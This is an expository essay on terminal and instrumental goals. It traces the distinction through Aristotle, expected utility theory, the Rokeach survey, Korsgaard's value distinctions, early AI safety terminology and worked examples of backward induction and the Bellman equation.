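# Instrumental and ultimate goals in expected utility maximisers

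## Ends, means and expected utility

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake (philosophers usually write "final end"). An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because the agent expects it to lead to something else it wants. For example, someone who wants a bar of chocolate might look for her car keys so that she can start the car, drive to the shop and buy one. If her only reason for wanting to eat the chocolate is that she enjoys it, eating it is a terminal goal. Finding the keys, starting the car and reaching the shop are instrumental goals, since she wants each because she expects it to lead to the next step.

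The distinction is at least as old as Greek philosophy. It takes a more exact form in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The standard model there is the *expected utility maximiser*, an agent that picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability. Classical economists often used the model to describe how people choose, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an account of how they should choose. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced machines to behave like expected utility maximisers. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) concludes that the simplest argument for this expectation fails.

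The car and the chocolate are common examples on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, which defines the two kinds of goal by cause and effect. The value of a terminal goal usually doesn't depend on what happens later, so the pleasure of eating chocolate at eight o'clock is good whatever happens at nine. The value of an instrumental goal does depend on what follows, so finding the car keys is no use if the shop is shut. For the same reason, it makes no sense to add up the value of the keys, the car, the shop and the chocolate, since the sum would count one bar of chocolate four times. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful and not because they love making it. In a mind that works well, an instrumental goal lasts only as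 long as it is useful, so the search for the keys can stop if a neighbour turns up with chocolate.

A means can "lead to" an end in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about an end as a means. Flicking a switch causes the room to light up, registering for a conference satisfies a precondition for attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata rather than a cause of it.

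The same thing can be both a terminal and an instrumental goal. A cellist may play for the sake of playing and also to contribute to a string quartet. If she would still play even if nothing came of it, playing is a terminal goal of hers.

### Where chains of wants stop

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that chains of this kind must come to an end. He started from the crafts. Bridle-makers serve riders, riders serve the general's strategy, and in each case people pursue the lower craft's end for the sake of the higher one's. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end. Aristotle thought that all our wanting would then be "empty and vain", because the point of each want would depend on the next and no want would have a point of its own. He concluded that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else. If we desire some end for its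 own sake, and everything else for the sake of that end, it must be the chief good.

Readers have long argued over a gap here. Even if every chain of reasons stops at some end, it does not follow that all chains stop at the same one. The woman with the car keys may also buy a train ticket to visit her sister, whose company she enjoys for itself, and this chain stops at a different end from her first. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* repeats a comparison, found in the scholar Terence Irwin, with roads, which all end somewhere but need not all end in the same place.

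Whether Aristotle himself made this mistake is less clear. Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach thought he did, but Anthony Kenny and Bernard Williams, among others, replied that he may only have been supposing a single end and asking what would follow. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005) develops another reading, first proposed by Michael Wedin, which shows how the two claims are related. An end is *universal* if people pursue every end because of it, and *non-instrumental* if nobody pursues it because of any other end. Neither property guarantees the other. If chocolate and the sister's company are both non-instrumental ends, neither is universal, because nobody pursues one for the sake of the other. And if there were two universal ends, people would pursue each for the sake of the other, so neither would be non-instrumental.

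Together, though, the two claims imply that there is exactly one non-instrumental end, and that it is universal. Let *a* be a universal end. People pursue every other end because of *a*, so if some end is non-instrumental, it can only be *a*. There can be no second universal end, because people would then pursue *a* for the sake of that end. On this reading, the regress argument is meant to show that if there is a universal end, there is only one and people don't pursue it for the sake of anything else, rather than to prove that a universal end exists.

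Vranas also pointed out a smaller gap in the regress argument. A chain can run in a circle, so it can fail to stop without being infinite. A man might work to earn, earn to eat, and eat to have the strength to work. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answered that somebody caught in such a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. That seems right if he wants each thing only for the sake of the next. But if he also enjoys his dinner, he wants something for its own sake even though the circle remains.

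Aristotle allowed that there might be several final ends, in which case he was looking for the most final of them. He ranked wealth and flutes lowest, since we choose them only for the sake of something else. He ranked honour, pleasure, reason and virtue higher, because we would choose them even if nothing resulted from them, though we also choose them for the sake of happiness. He ranked happiness highest, as the only thing nobody chooses for the sake of anything else. Aquinas, in *Man's Ultimate End* in the *Summa Theologiae*, argued that a person can have only one ultimate end at a time, because an ultimate end must leave nothing else to desire. Hobbes, in *Of the Difference of Manners* in *Leviathan*, denied that there is any such end and described happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to the next.

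### The expected utility formula

Decision theorists can leave this dispute open, because their formula works whether an agent has one terminal goal or fifty. The formula uses three concepts. An *outcome* is a description of everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. The *probability* of an outcome given an action is how likely the agent thinks that outcome would be if she took that action. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers more.

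The averaging is the same as in a bet. Bales's example is a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is half of 10 minus half of 4, which is £3. But money is not all that people care about, so the general formula has utilities in its place:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. The maximiser works out this sum for every action open to her, or behaves as if she had, and takes the action with the largest sum.

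Suppose that the woman on Sunday evening can drive to the supermarket, where she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of finding chocolate, or walk to a kiosk, where she puts the chance at 60 per cent. She minds neither the drive nor the walk. Give an evening with chocolate a utility of 10 and an evening without it a utility of 0:

EU(drive) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9  
EU(walk) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

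She drives. If she hated driving, "an evening with chocolate" would be too coarse a description, and she would need separate outcomes for chocolate after a drive and chocolate after a walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes a similar point with a choice of drinks. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". Outcomes can also include features of the action itself. An agent who objects to lying can rank every outcome she reaches by lying below the same outcome reached honestly.

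An agent with a single utility function can have many terminal goals, so the number U(o) is not equivalent to Aristotle's single last end. An outcome o can include chocolate, a visit to a sister and a clear conscience, each of which the agent wants for its own sake, and U(o) represents only how she trades them off against one another.

### What the representation theorems show

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences alone. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok for a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, then adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If this happens when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's utility must be 3/4. The end points are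 arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and leaves all her choices the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two options (completeness).
- If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity).
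- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
- Mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options does not reverse her preference between them (independence).

If a person satisfies all four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

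Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, which real choices seldom do. Leonard Savage removed this restriction in 1954. In his theory, an action is a list of the outcomes it yields in each possible state of the world. For example, a walk without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day is dry and miserable if it rains. Savage showed how to derive both a utility function for the outcomes and a probability function for the states from an agent's preferences over such actions, provided those preferences satisfy six axioms. An observer could in principle work out what the agent wants and believes from her preferences alone.

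An agent with coherent preferences can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. This does not imply that the agent does any arithmetic, and it puts almost no limit on what she wants. It also does not imply that people in fact have coherent preferences. The economist Maurice Allais devised a counterexample with a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2500, 66 pay $2400 and one pays nothing. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch, and prefer 33 tickets that pay $2500 to 34 that pay $2400. This pair of choices violates independence, and no utility function over sums of money fits both.

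Describing the outcomes more finely can make the Allais preferences consistent with expected utility theory. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2400 comes with regret, so perhaps it should count as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. But the same method would make almost any pattern of choice consistent with the theory, which would then rule out almost nothing. Calling someone an expected utility maximiser is informative only once we specify which differences between outcomes matter to her, and that is already a claim about her goals.

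### A rule of choice, not a goal

"Maximise expected utility" is a rule for choosing actions given what an agent wants, not a further aim of getting as much utility as possible. The woman wants chocolate, and the rule would work equally well for someone who loathes it. Multiplying all her utilities by a thousand makes every expected utility a thousand times larger. That would be a huge gain if she wanted utility itself, but she makes the same choices and gets the same chocolate.

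Decision theorists disagree about what utilities measure. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood takes a utility function to measure only how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others. Others are willing to treat utility as a real mental state that her preferences help to reveal. The disagreement hardly matters here, because even if utility is the real strength of a desire, how strongly an agent desires chocolate does not change what she desires. She also does not need to have the expected utility rule in mind when she acts. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, so a rational agent may never have heard of it.

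In Savage's theory, the agent values outcomes for themselves and actions for the outcomes they may bring. The theory has no place for the steps in between, such as having the keys. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 gives a desirability to every proposition that the agent thinks possible, including "the keys are in my pocket". But it has no separate class of ultimate outcomes, so the keys and the chocolate get the same kind of number. The calculation for Sunday evening contains one action, driving to the supermarket, and two outcomes, with chocolate and without. It doesn't include the keys, although the agent cannot drive without them. Where do instrumental goals appear in a formula that contains only actions and outcomes?

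## The Rokeach Value Survey: what the terms mean in different fields

Researchers in different fields use the word "instrumental" differently. One well-known use comes from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 published a questionnaire listing 18 "terminal" values and 18 "instrumental" values. Respondents ranked the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. The terminal values include freedom, happiness, wisdom, salvation, family security and a world at peace. The instrumental values include honesty, courage, politeness, ambition, obedience and cleanliness.

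For Rokeach, a terminal value was a state that a person would like to reach in life, and an instrumental value was a preferred way of behaving, which he thought of as a means to such states. But people may value a way of behaving for its own sake. A man who returns a lost wallet when nobody would have known if he had kept it may simply care about being honest, in which case a decision theorist would count honesty among his terminal goals. Conversely, national security is on Rokeach's terminal list, though most people probably want it as a means to being safe. Love is on both lists, as a state to reach and as a way to behave. Since respondents rank the lists separately and give no reasons, a completed survey doesn't show what a person wants for its own sake.

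Psychologists have tried to reduce the 36 values to a few factors, without consistent success. Feather and Peay, in *The Structure of Terminal and Instrumental Values* (1975), analysed rankings by students at two Australian colleges, treating values as close together if the same people tended to rank them high. The resulting dimensions were fairly easy to interpret but agreed only in part with an earlier analysis by Rokeach. When American students later sorted the values by similarity, individual achievement and affiliation with others emerged as dimensions of both the terminal and instrumental lists, which suggests that similar motives lie behind both.

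Some of the trouble comes from asking respondents to rank the values. The ranks in a list of 18 always add up to 171, so a respondent who moves freedom up has to move something else down, even if she cares about both. *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey* (Posner and Munson, 1980) used a rating scale instead and found two distinct categories of value among students, parents, businessmen and the general public, as Rokeach's division would predict.

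The survey's wording is also ambiguous. In *Multiple Interpretations of the Rokeach Value Survey* (1993), Gibbins and Walker asked 71 people which of several readings of each terminal value they had in mind. The answers varied widely, and for all but one value the readings did not reduce to a single factor. Gibbins and Walker suggested that the values look independent only because the survey measures each one badly.

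Later psychologists mostly grouped values by motive. *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* proposed eight groups, including enjoyment, security and achievement, and tested them on ratings from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany. Shalom Schwartz later settled on ten types of value, a system that de Wet and colleagues (2022) say superseded Rokeach's.

### Weber's two kinds of rational action

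The sociologist Max Weber had used "instrumental" in another sense, for a kind of action. In *Economy and Society* he called an action *instrumentally rational* if the actor uses his expectations about things and other people as means to ends he has weighed up. He called an action *value-rational* if the actor believes the behaviour is worthwhile in itself, on ethical, aesthetic or religious grounds, regardless of its prospects of success. The man with the wallet is value-rational if he would return it whatever the consequences, although Rokeach classed honesty as an "instrumental" value.

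An expected utility maximiser can value honesty for its own sake, but not quite as unconditionally as the person in Weber's purest case. Suppose a man would rather tell the truth and gain a pound than tell the truth and gain nothing, and prefers either to lying and gaining a million pounds. If he won't accept even the smallest risk of lying, no gamble between the first option and the third is exactly as good to him as the second. This violates the continuity condition, so no standard utility function fits his preferences. A maximiser who gives honesty a very large utility would behave like him in nearly every real situation, but would lie if enough were at stake.

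Many later writers use "instrumental rationality" to mean skill in choosing means to an end, without assessing the end itself. The economist Amartya Sen mocked this idea with the example of a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife, to whom an adviser concerned only with means would recommend a sharper one.

### Four contrasts

People use "terminal", "ultimate", "primary", "intrinsic" and their opposites for at least four contrasts:

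- whether somebody wants a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else;
- whether it has a high or a low priority for her;
- whether it is a general aim or a specific step;
- whether its value comes from its own nature or from its relations to other things.

Terminal and instrumental goals differ only in whether the agent wants them for their own sake. An instrumental goal can still be a high priority. A diabetic wants insulin only for what it does, but may want it more than anything he enjoys. A terminal goal can be very specific, such as eating a particular bar of chocolate on a particular Sunday, and an instrumental goal can be very general, such as getting rich, which most people want for the sake of what money buys.

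The contrast between a thing's own nature and its relations causes more confusion, because philosophers have often called whatever we want for its own sake "intrinsically" good. Korsgaard argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) that this treats two distinctions as one. Langton writes in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) that the distinction between ends and means concerns how *we value* things, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns how things *have* their value. An intrinsically good thing has its value in itself, and an extrinsically good thing gets it from some other source.

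One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it with travel and adventure among the things they have always wanted. So they don't value it only for its warmth. But nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economic and symbolic conditions. Korsgaard concluded that people can value the coat partly for its own sake even though its value depends on things outside it. She found the same structure in Kant's view of happiness. We always want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only when a person of good will has it.

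In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker replied that the coat cannot be good for its own sake. On one common view, a thing is good for its own sake only if its value does not depend on the value of something else. Korsgaard accepts that the coat is valuable partly because it keeps out the cold. Keeping out the cold is valuable because of something further, such as health. The coat's value depends on the value of health, so it fails this test. Tucker argues that two other accounts of final value rule out the coat in much the same way, and thinks examples like it are really cases of sentimental value.

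Tucker's argument has force about what is good for its own sake, but less bearing on what people want for its own sake. Tucker extends it to what it is fitting to care about in this way, but people can care about things when it is not fitting. If a woman would still want the mink coat in a country where it never got cold, and wanted nothing further from it, the coat is one of her terminal goals.

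In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) accepted Korsgaard's conclusion but not her argument for it, because the "source" of a thing's value can mean either what gives the thing its value or the features we value it for. Whether a chess move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board. It also depends on human conventions, but these are not features of the move. In the same way, our desires might give a thing its value even if we desire it only for features of its own. They preferred examples such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its relation to her. They argued that a wish to feel connected to Diana may help to cause this attitude without making the dress a mere means to the connection.

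Langton amended both of Korsgaard's distinctions. A man who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage does not value it for its own sake, but he need not value it for its effects either. "For the sake of something else" therefore covers such associations and *constitutive ends* (parts or instances of a further end) as well as means. A thing can also have instrumental value before anyone values it, as penicillin did before its discovery, but an agent has an instrumental goal only if she expects it to lead to something she wants.

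Philosophers disagree about whether usefulness is a kind of value or only a tendency to bring about something of value. *Instrumental Values* (2002), by Rønnow-Rasmussen, argues that if usefulness is a kind of value, it is a kind of extrinsic final value.

### Primary and secondary goals

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill uses "secondary" to mean subordinate. He takes happiness as the ultimate standard of conduct and defends "secondary principles", such as rules against murder and theft, as guides to it. He compares them to landmarks and direction-posts for a traveller who already knows his destination. These principles recommend nearer ends, which we pursue for the sake of happiness. When two of them conflict, we have to go back to happiness to decide between them.

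In research on persuasion, *Primary and Secondary Goals in the Production of Interpersonal Influence Messages* (Dillard, Segrin and Harden, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of goal that a speaker has when she tries to get someone to do something. The *primary goal* is the change she wants to bring about in the other person, and it is the reason she speaks. *Secondary goals* are other concerns that shape how she goes about it, rather than means to the primary goal. The paper identifies five: living up to her own standards, behaving appropriately, keeping the relationship, not spending too much effort or money, and not getting too anxious.

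For example, suppose the woman who wants chocolate finds that her car won't start, and asks a friend for a lift. Her primary goal is to get the lift, which she wants only as a way to get the chocolate. Keeping the friendship is a secondary goal, because it limits how hard she presses him, but she may well want it for its own sake. In that case, her primary goal is instrumental and her secondary goal is terminal.

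The secondary goal can also be the more important of the two. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to her, as before, the friendship is worth 100, and the two utilities add up. Her friend hesitates to give her the lift. She thinks that if she presses him, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will get the lift and the chocolate without harming the friendship, and a 20 per cent chance that they will quarrel and she will lose both the lift and the friendship.

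EU(press him) = 0.8 × (100 + 10) + 0.2 × 0 = 88  
EU(drop the request) = 100

She drops the request. Feng (2014), in *A Critical Review of the Primary/Secondary Goal Framework*, describes the same possibility in Dillard's theory, where the speaker gives up or never asks if secondary goals are important enough. When the primary and secondary goals are more evenly matched, she may look for a less damaging way to ask.

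A goal is primary because of its role in the conversation, and that role can change from one minute to the next. Feng repeats an example in which a couple sit down to talk about their relationship, so the relationship is the primary goal. If one of them starts urging the other to phone more often, changing that behaviour becomes primary for a while. Feng also reports a survey by Sabee of 269 undergraduates who recalled talking to an instructor about a disappointing grade. Of these, 66 per cent said the conversation was mainly about getting the grade changed, and only 9 per cent said it was about learning to do better. Students often want good grades to get a job or a place on a course, so many of these primary goals were probably instrumental.

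### From "supergoal" to "terminal value"

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early work on AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term *supergoals* for the goals from which everything else in a system gets its desirability. He compared supergoals and subgoals to ends and means. He proposed an AI with a single supergoal, "Friendliness" towards people. Such an AI would improve itself only because it predicted that this would make it better at being Friendly. It would not want to do anything that did not lead to Friendliness, so it would have no such desire to suppress.

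In this design, desirability passes backwards along predictions, from an end to whatever the AI expects to lead to it. This can fail when one prediction is chained to another. Going to the nearest shop gets the woman to a shop, and getting to a shop usually gets her chocolate. But if the nearest shop sells only paint, going there has no value for her, even though both predictions are generally true.

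Yudkowsky separated these terms from *parent goal* and *child goal* in *Re: ethics is knowable* (2001), a message to a mailing list in June of the same year. Starting the car is the parent goal of finding the keys, but it is still a subgoal because the woman wants it only for the sake of something else. Yudkowsky added that an ideal reasoner would not need subgoals, because it could judge each decision directly by whether it would eventually lead to a supergoal. He called subgoals "way stations" that save computing power.

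Hal Finney (2001) replied that AI researchers already used "supergoal" for what Yudkowsky was calling a parent goal. He also doubted that the new distinction was meaningful, since people are often wrong about why they do things and may pursue as an end something that really serves to attract a partner. Yudkowsky answered that "supergoal" had always had two meanings, one for a relation between two goals and one for a category of goal. We can ask what a system's supergoals are, but to ask about parent goals we have to say which goal they are parents of. He thought it mattered whether a hidden motive is represented in the person's mind, perhaps unconsciously, or is only a fact about how the desire evolved. That seems the right test, although it may be hard to apply.

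"Terminal value" has since replaced "supergoal". *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls "supergoal" non-standard. The entry says that people sometimes call a goal "terminal" only relative to the steps below it. For a future AI with general intelligence, it reserves the term for the top level of the system's own goals, not for the purpose its makers had in building it.

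Their entry also shows how easily the two contrasts are confused. It treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, and "instrumental" and "extrinsic" too, the pairings Korsgaard warned against. One of its examples is a simple chess program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead, which it describes as a means to an implicit terminal value of winning. But if nothing in the program represents winning, winning may be only its makers' purpose. The entry also says that the terminal value of an AI with a utility function is to maximise that function, which confuses the rule the AI uses to choose with its goal. For example, an AI whose function gives higher numbers to outcomes with more chocolate has chocolate as its terminal goal.

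The table translates the main terms into the vocabulary of terminal and instrumental goals.

| Term | Where it occurs | Meaning | Terminal or instrumental goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value | Rokeach's survey | A desirable state of life | Either |
| Instrumental value | Rokeach's survey | A desirable way of behaving | Either |
| Value-rational action | Weber's sociology | Action for the worth of the behaviour itself | The behaviour is a terminal goal |
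| Final good | Philosophy of value | Something good for its own sake | Terminal, if the agent wants it that way |
| Intrinsic good | Philosophy of value | Something with its value in itself | Either, since people can want it as a means |
| Secondary principle | Mill's ethics | A guide to happiness | What it recommends is instrumental |
| Primary goal | Research on persuasion | What the speaker is trying to bring about | Either |
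| Secondary goal | Research on persuasion | A concern that limits how she tries | Either |
| Parent goal | Early AI safety writing | A goal that some other goal serves | Either |
| Supergoal | Early AI safety writing | Something desirable in itself to the system | Terminal |
| Terminal value | Current AI safety writing | A top-level goal of the system itself | Terminal |

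## The penicillin decision: a maximiser's values worked out

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains how instrumental goals fit into expected utility maximisation, even though the formula contains only actions and outcomes. In its example, a man's sister has pneumonia. He can give her penicillin or withhold it, and she will either live or die. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

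EU(give penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9  
EU(withhold it) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

He gives her the drug. In English, we would say that he wants to save his sister and also that he wants to give her penicillin. In the calculation, only her life has a utility. Penicillin appears in the name of an action, and the steps by which it works, such as the bacteria dying, don't appear at all. Each action leads straight to an outcome, with no event in between that could be a means, so the instrumental values have, in Yudkowsky's words, "vanished entirely".

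The brother loses nothing by this if his probabilities are right. But unless he has records of many similar patients, he will have to work out the 0.9 and the 0.3 from what penicillin does to the infection and what the infection does to his sister.

### An event in between

Suppose penicillin affects her survival only by clearing the infection. The infection clears with probability 0.875 if she gets the drug and 0.125 if she doesn't. She is certain to live if it clears and has a 0.2 chance of living if it persists.

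EU(give penicillin) = 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9  
EU(withhold it) = 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3

The totals and utilities are the same as before, but we can now calculate an instrumental value. The brother's expected utility is 1 if the infection has cleared and 0.2 if it persists, so clearing it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to him. His utility function assigns no value to clearing the infection itself, so the whole 0.8 comes from the better chance that his sister will live.

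Penicillin raises the chance of clearing the infection by 0.75, and clearing it is worth 0.8, so the drug is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* describes desirability as passing backwards from an end to whatever leads to it. Here it passes from her life to the cleared infection, then to the drug, and shrinks at each step because neither link is certain.

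### Working backwards

The value of a means also depends on what the agent can do later. Suppose a surgeon can operate if the infection persists, raising the sister's chance of living from 0.2 to 0.6. Her brother would agree to the operation, so a persistent infection now leaves him with an expected utility of 0.6. Clearing the infection is therefore worth only 0.4, and penicillin is worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, half as much as before, even though the drug is just as effective.

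To find these numbers, we had to start at the end, with the operation, and work back to the penicillin. This method is called *backward induction*. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, gave it a general form for decisions made in stages to reach the best final state. The alternative is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the results. With ten stages and four options at each, there are over a million sequences. If chance plays a part, a complete plan has to specify what to do in every situation that might come up, so the number of plans is far larger.

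Bellman pointed out that nobody needs so much information. To act well, an agent only has to know what to do now, given the present state. His *principle of optimality* is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. We can therefore give each state a single number, its *value*, which is the expected utility still to come from that state if the agent acts well from then on. The value of a state equals the value of the best action available there, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols:

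V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

In this *Bellman equation*, *s* is the present state, *a* is an action, *s′* is a possible next state, and "max over a" means taking the action that makes the sum largest. A final outcome leaves nothing to decide, so its value is its utility, V(o) = U(o). For the sister with a persistent infection, operating has a value of 0.6 and waiting has a value of 0.2, so the value of the state is 0.6.

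The saving can be very large. If there are ten possible states at each of ten stages, and four options in each state, the agent has to make at most 400 assessments.

Some things that an agent wants for their own sake come along the way and not at the end. If its total utility is the sum of what it gains at each step, the equation becomes:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

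R is what the agent gains for its own sake in this step, and V(s′) is what it can still expect afterwards, which is zero after the final step. Suppose the woman on her way to buy chocolate gets 1 from enjoying the drive, and can expect 9 from the chocolate when she arrives at the shop. Setting off is then worth 10, of which 1 is terminal and 9 instrumental. Machine learning researchers use this form of the equation and call R the *reward*, though rewarding a system for means as well as ends can cause problems.

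### The value of a queen

For many problems, even backward induction takes too long. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took checkmate as the game's ultimate goal. In principle, a machine could work back from every possible ending and label each position a win, a draw or a loss. But a player usually has about 30 legal moves, and Shannon took 40 moves as a typical game length, which gives roughly 10¹²⁰ lines of play.

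He proposed that the machine look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good each position is. The estimate is mostly a count of pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, "other things being equal (!)". He included checkmate in the same sum by giving the king 200, more than all the other terms could add up to, so that no gain in pieces could make up for losing the king.

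The 9 points for a queen are an instrumental value that people worked out beforehand from experience of many games. Shannon warned that rules of this sort have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that particular positions can contradict them. Magnus Carlsen won the last game of the 2016 world championship by giving up his queen on the fiftieth move. Sergey Karjakin could capture it in two ways, but both allowed checkmate on the next move, so he resigned. A queen is useful only for winning, and in that position giving it up forced checkmate, which mattered more than the 9 points.

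One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested, by analogy with chess programs, that all values may really be instrumental. A chess program stops calculating at some position and treats that position's score as final, although the game would go on. On this view, human life has no final position, so a "terminal" value may only be the point where we stop calculating. Another reader replied that only wins, losses and draws are terminal for a chess player, because "terminal" describes what the player prefers, not how far she has looked ahead.

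The reply seems right. A player with unlimited time to calculate would no longer need the 9 points, since she could see whether each position was won. She would still need her preference for winning, because calculation could not replace it.

### When the link fails

Instrumental values change with an agent's beliefs even if its utilities stay fixed. Suppose the brother comes to believe that penicillin makes the infection worse, so that the infection clears with probability 0.125 if he gives the drug and 0.875 if he withholds it. Giving penicillin now has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so the drug's value falls from 0.6 to −0.6. His sister's life still has a utility of 1. Clearing the infection is still worth 0.8 (leaving out the operation), since he has not changed his mind about what happens after it clears.

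Yudkowsky applied this to political arguments. If one person thinks banning guns would reduce crime and another thinks it would increase crime, they agree that crime is bad and disagree about what causes it. Better evidence could in principle settle the matter, but each may conclude that the other doesn't care about people's lives. He doubted that arguments about female circumcision were of this kind, because the two sides probably have different ultimate goals.

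Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". It helps when one event tends to lead to another, regardless of what caused the first. An agent that wants C can then look for some B that leads to C, and then for some A that leads to B, which is much easier than checking whether each possible A leads to C. When the link between B and C fails, the agent should drop this shortcut and calculate the expected utility of the whole plan.

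In his example, you want to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, so you need to get into your car. You could do that by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, but then you couldn't drive the car to get the chocolate. "In the car" covers two states with very different values: sitting in a working car and sitting in a wreck. The same problem could arise with the penicillin. If the sister is allergic to it, the drug might clear the infection but kill her, and then "the infection has cleared" would no longer be worth 1.

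An agent can pursue the means to its goal without valuing them for their own sake. Drivers open car doors, for example, without having a terminal goal of opening them. Yudkowsky mentions the idea that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal goal of eating. But if the creature can foresee that it will starve, and that starving would prevent it from spreading its genes, it already has a reason to eat. An animal that cannot foresee this does need hunger to make it eat.

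People fall somewhere in between. One reader suggested that the brain adds the value of an outcome in itself to the value of what it leads to, stores the total, and rarely recalculates it. If so, people may struggle to tell by introspection which of their goals are terminal.

### Counting the same good twice

If the brother added a separate utility for clearing the infection, he would count his sister's life twice. The infection matters to him only because it might kill her, and the utility of 1 for her survival already includes that.

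In the original decision, the mistake does no harm. If he gives 1 point for her survival and a further 0.8 if she survives with the infection cleared, giving penicillin scores 1.6 and withholding it scores 0.4, so he still gives it. Now suppose a second treatment never clears the infection but usually makes the bacteria harmless, giving her a 0.95 chance of living. Her brother cares only whether she lives.

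| | Chance that she lives | Score with the infection counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.9 | 0.875 × 1.8 + 0.025 × 1 = 1.6 |
| Second treatment | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |

He should choose the second treatment. If he adds points for the means, he will choose penicillin by a wide margin and make his sister more likely to die.

Decision analysts warn against the same mistake. JPT, a magazine for the petroleum industry, describes a decision about a pipeline in which the fundamental objectives include preventing deaths, environmental damage and excessive costs. Reducing accidents is a means to several of these. If the analysts score each option for accidents and then again for deaths and damage, an option with few accidents gets credit twice for preventing the same harm. If the fundamental objectives were too hard to estimate, the analysts could score accidents instead, but they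 should not count both. According to a summary of the book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an objective that is fundamental in one decision may be a means in a larger one.

### The sister and the black hole

Yudkowsky raised an objection to defining terminal values as those that are desirable regardless of their consequences. He would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish to save her therefore seems to depend on consequences too, which might make it instrumental.

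We can answer this by giving both results a utility. Let the sister's recovery be worth 1, as before, and let the survival of the Earth be worth 1000. (Most people would put the Earth much higher, but the argument works for any large number.) There are four outcomes:

| | The Earth survives | A black hole swallows it |
|---|---|---|
| She recovers | 1001 | 1 |
| She dies | 1000 | 0 |

If her recovery would bring on the black hole, the brother has to choose between a high chance of the outcome worth 1 and a high chance of the outcome worth 1000. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1000 = 100.9, and withholding it has 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1000 = 700.3, so he withholds it, even though doing so grieves him.

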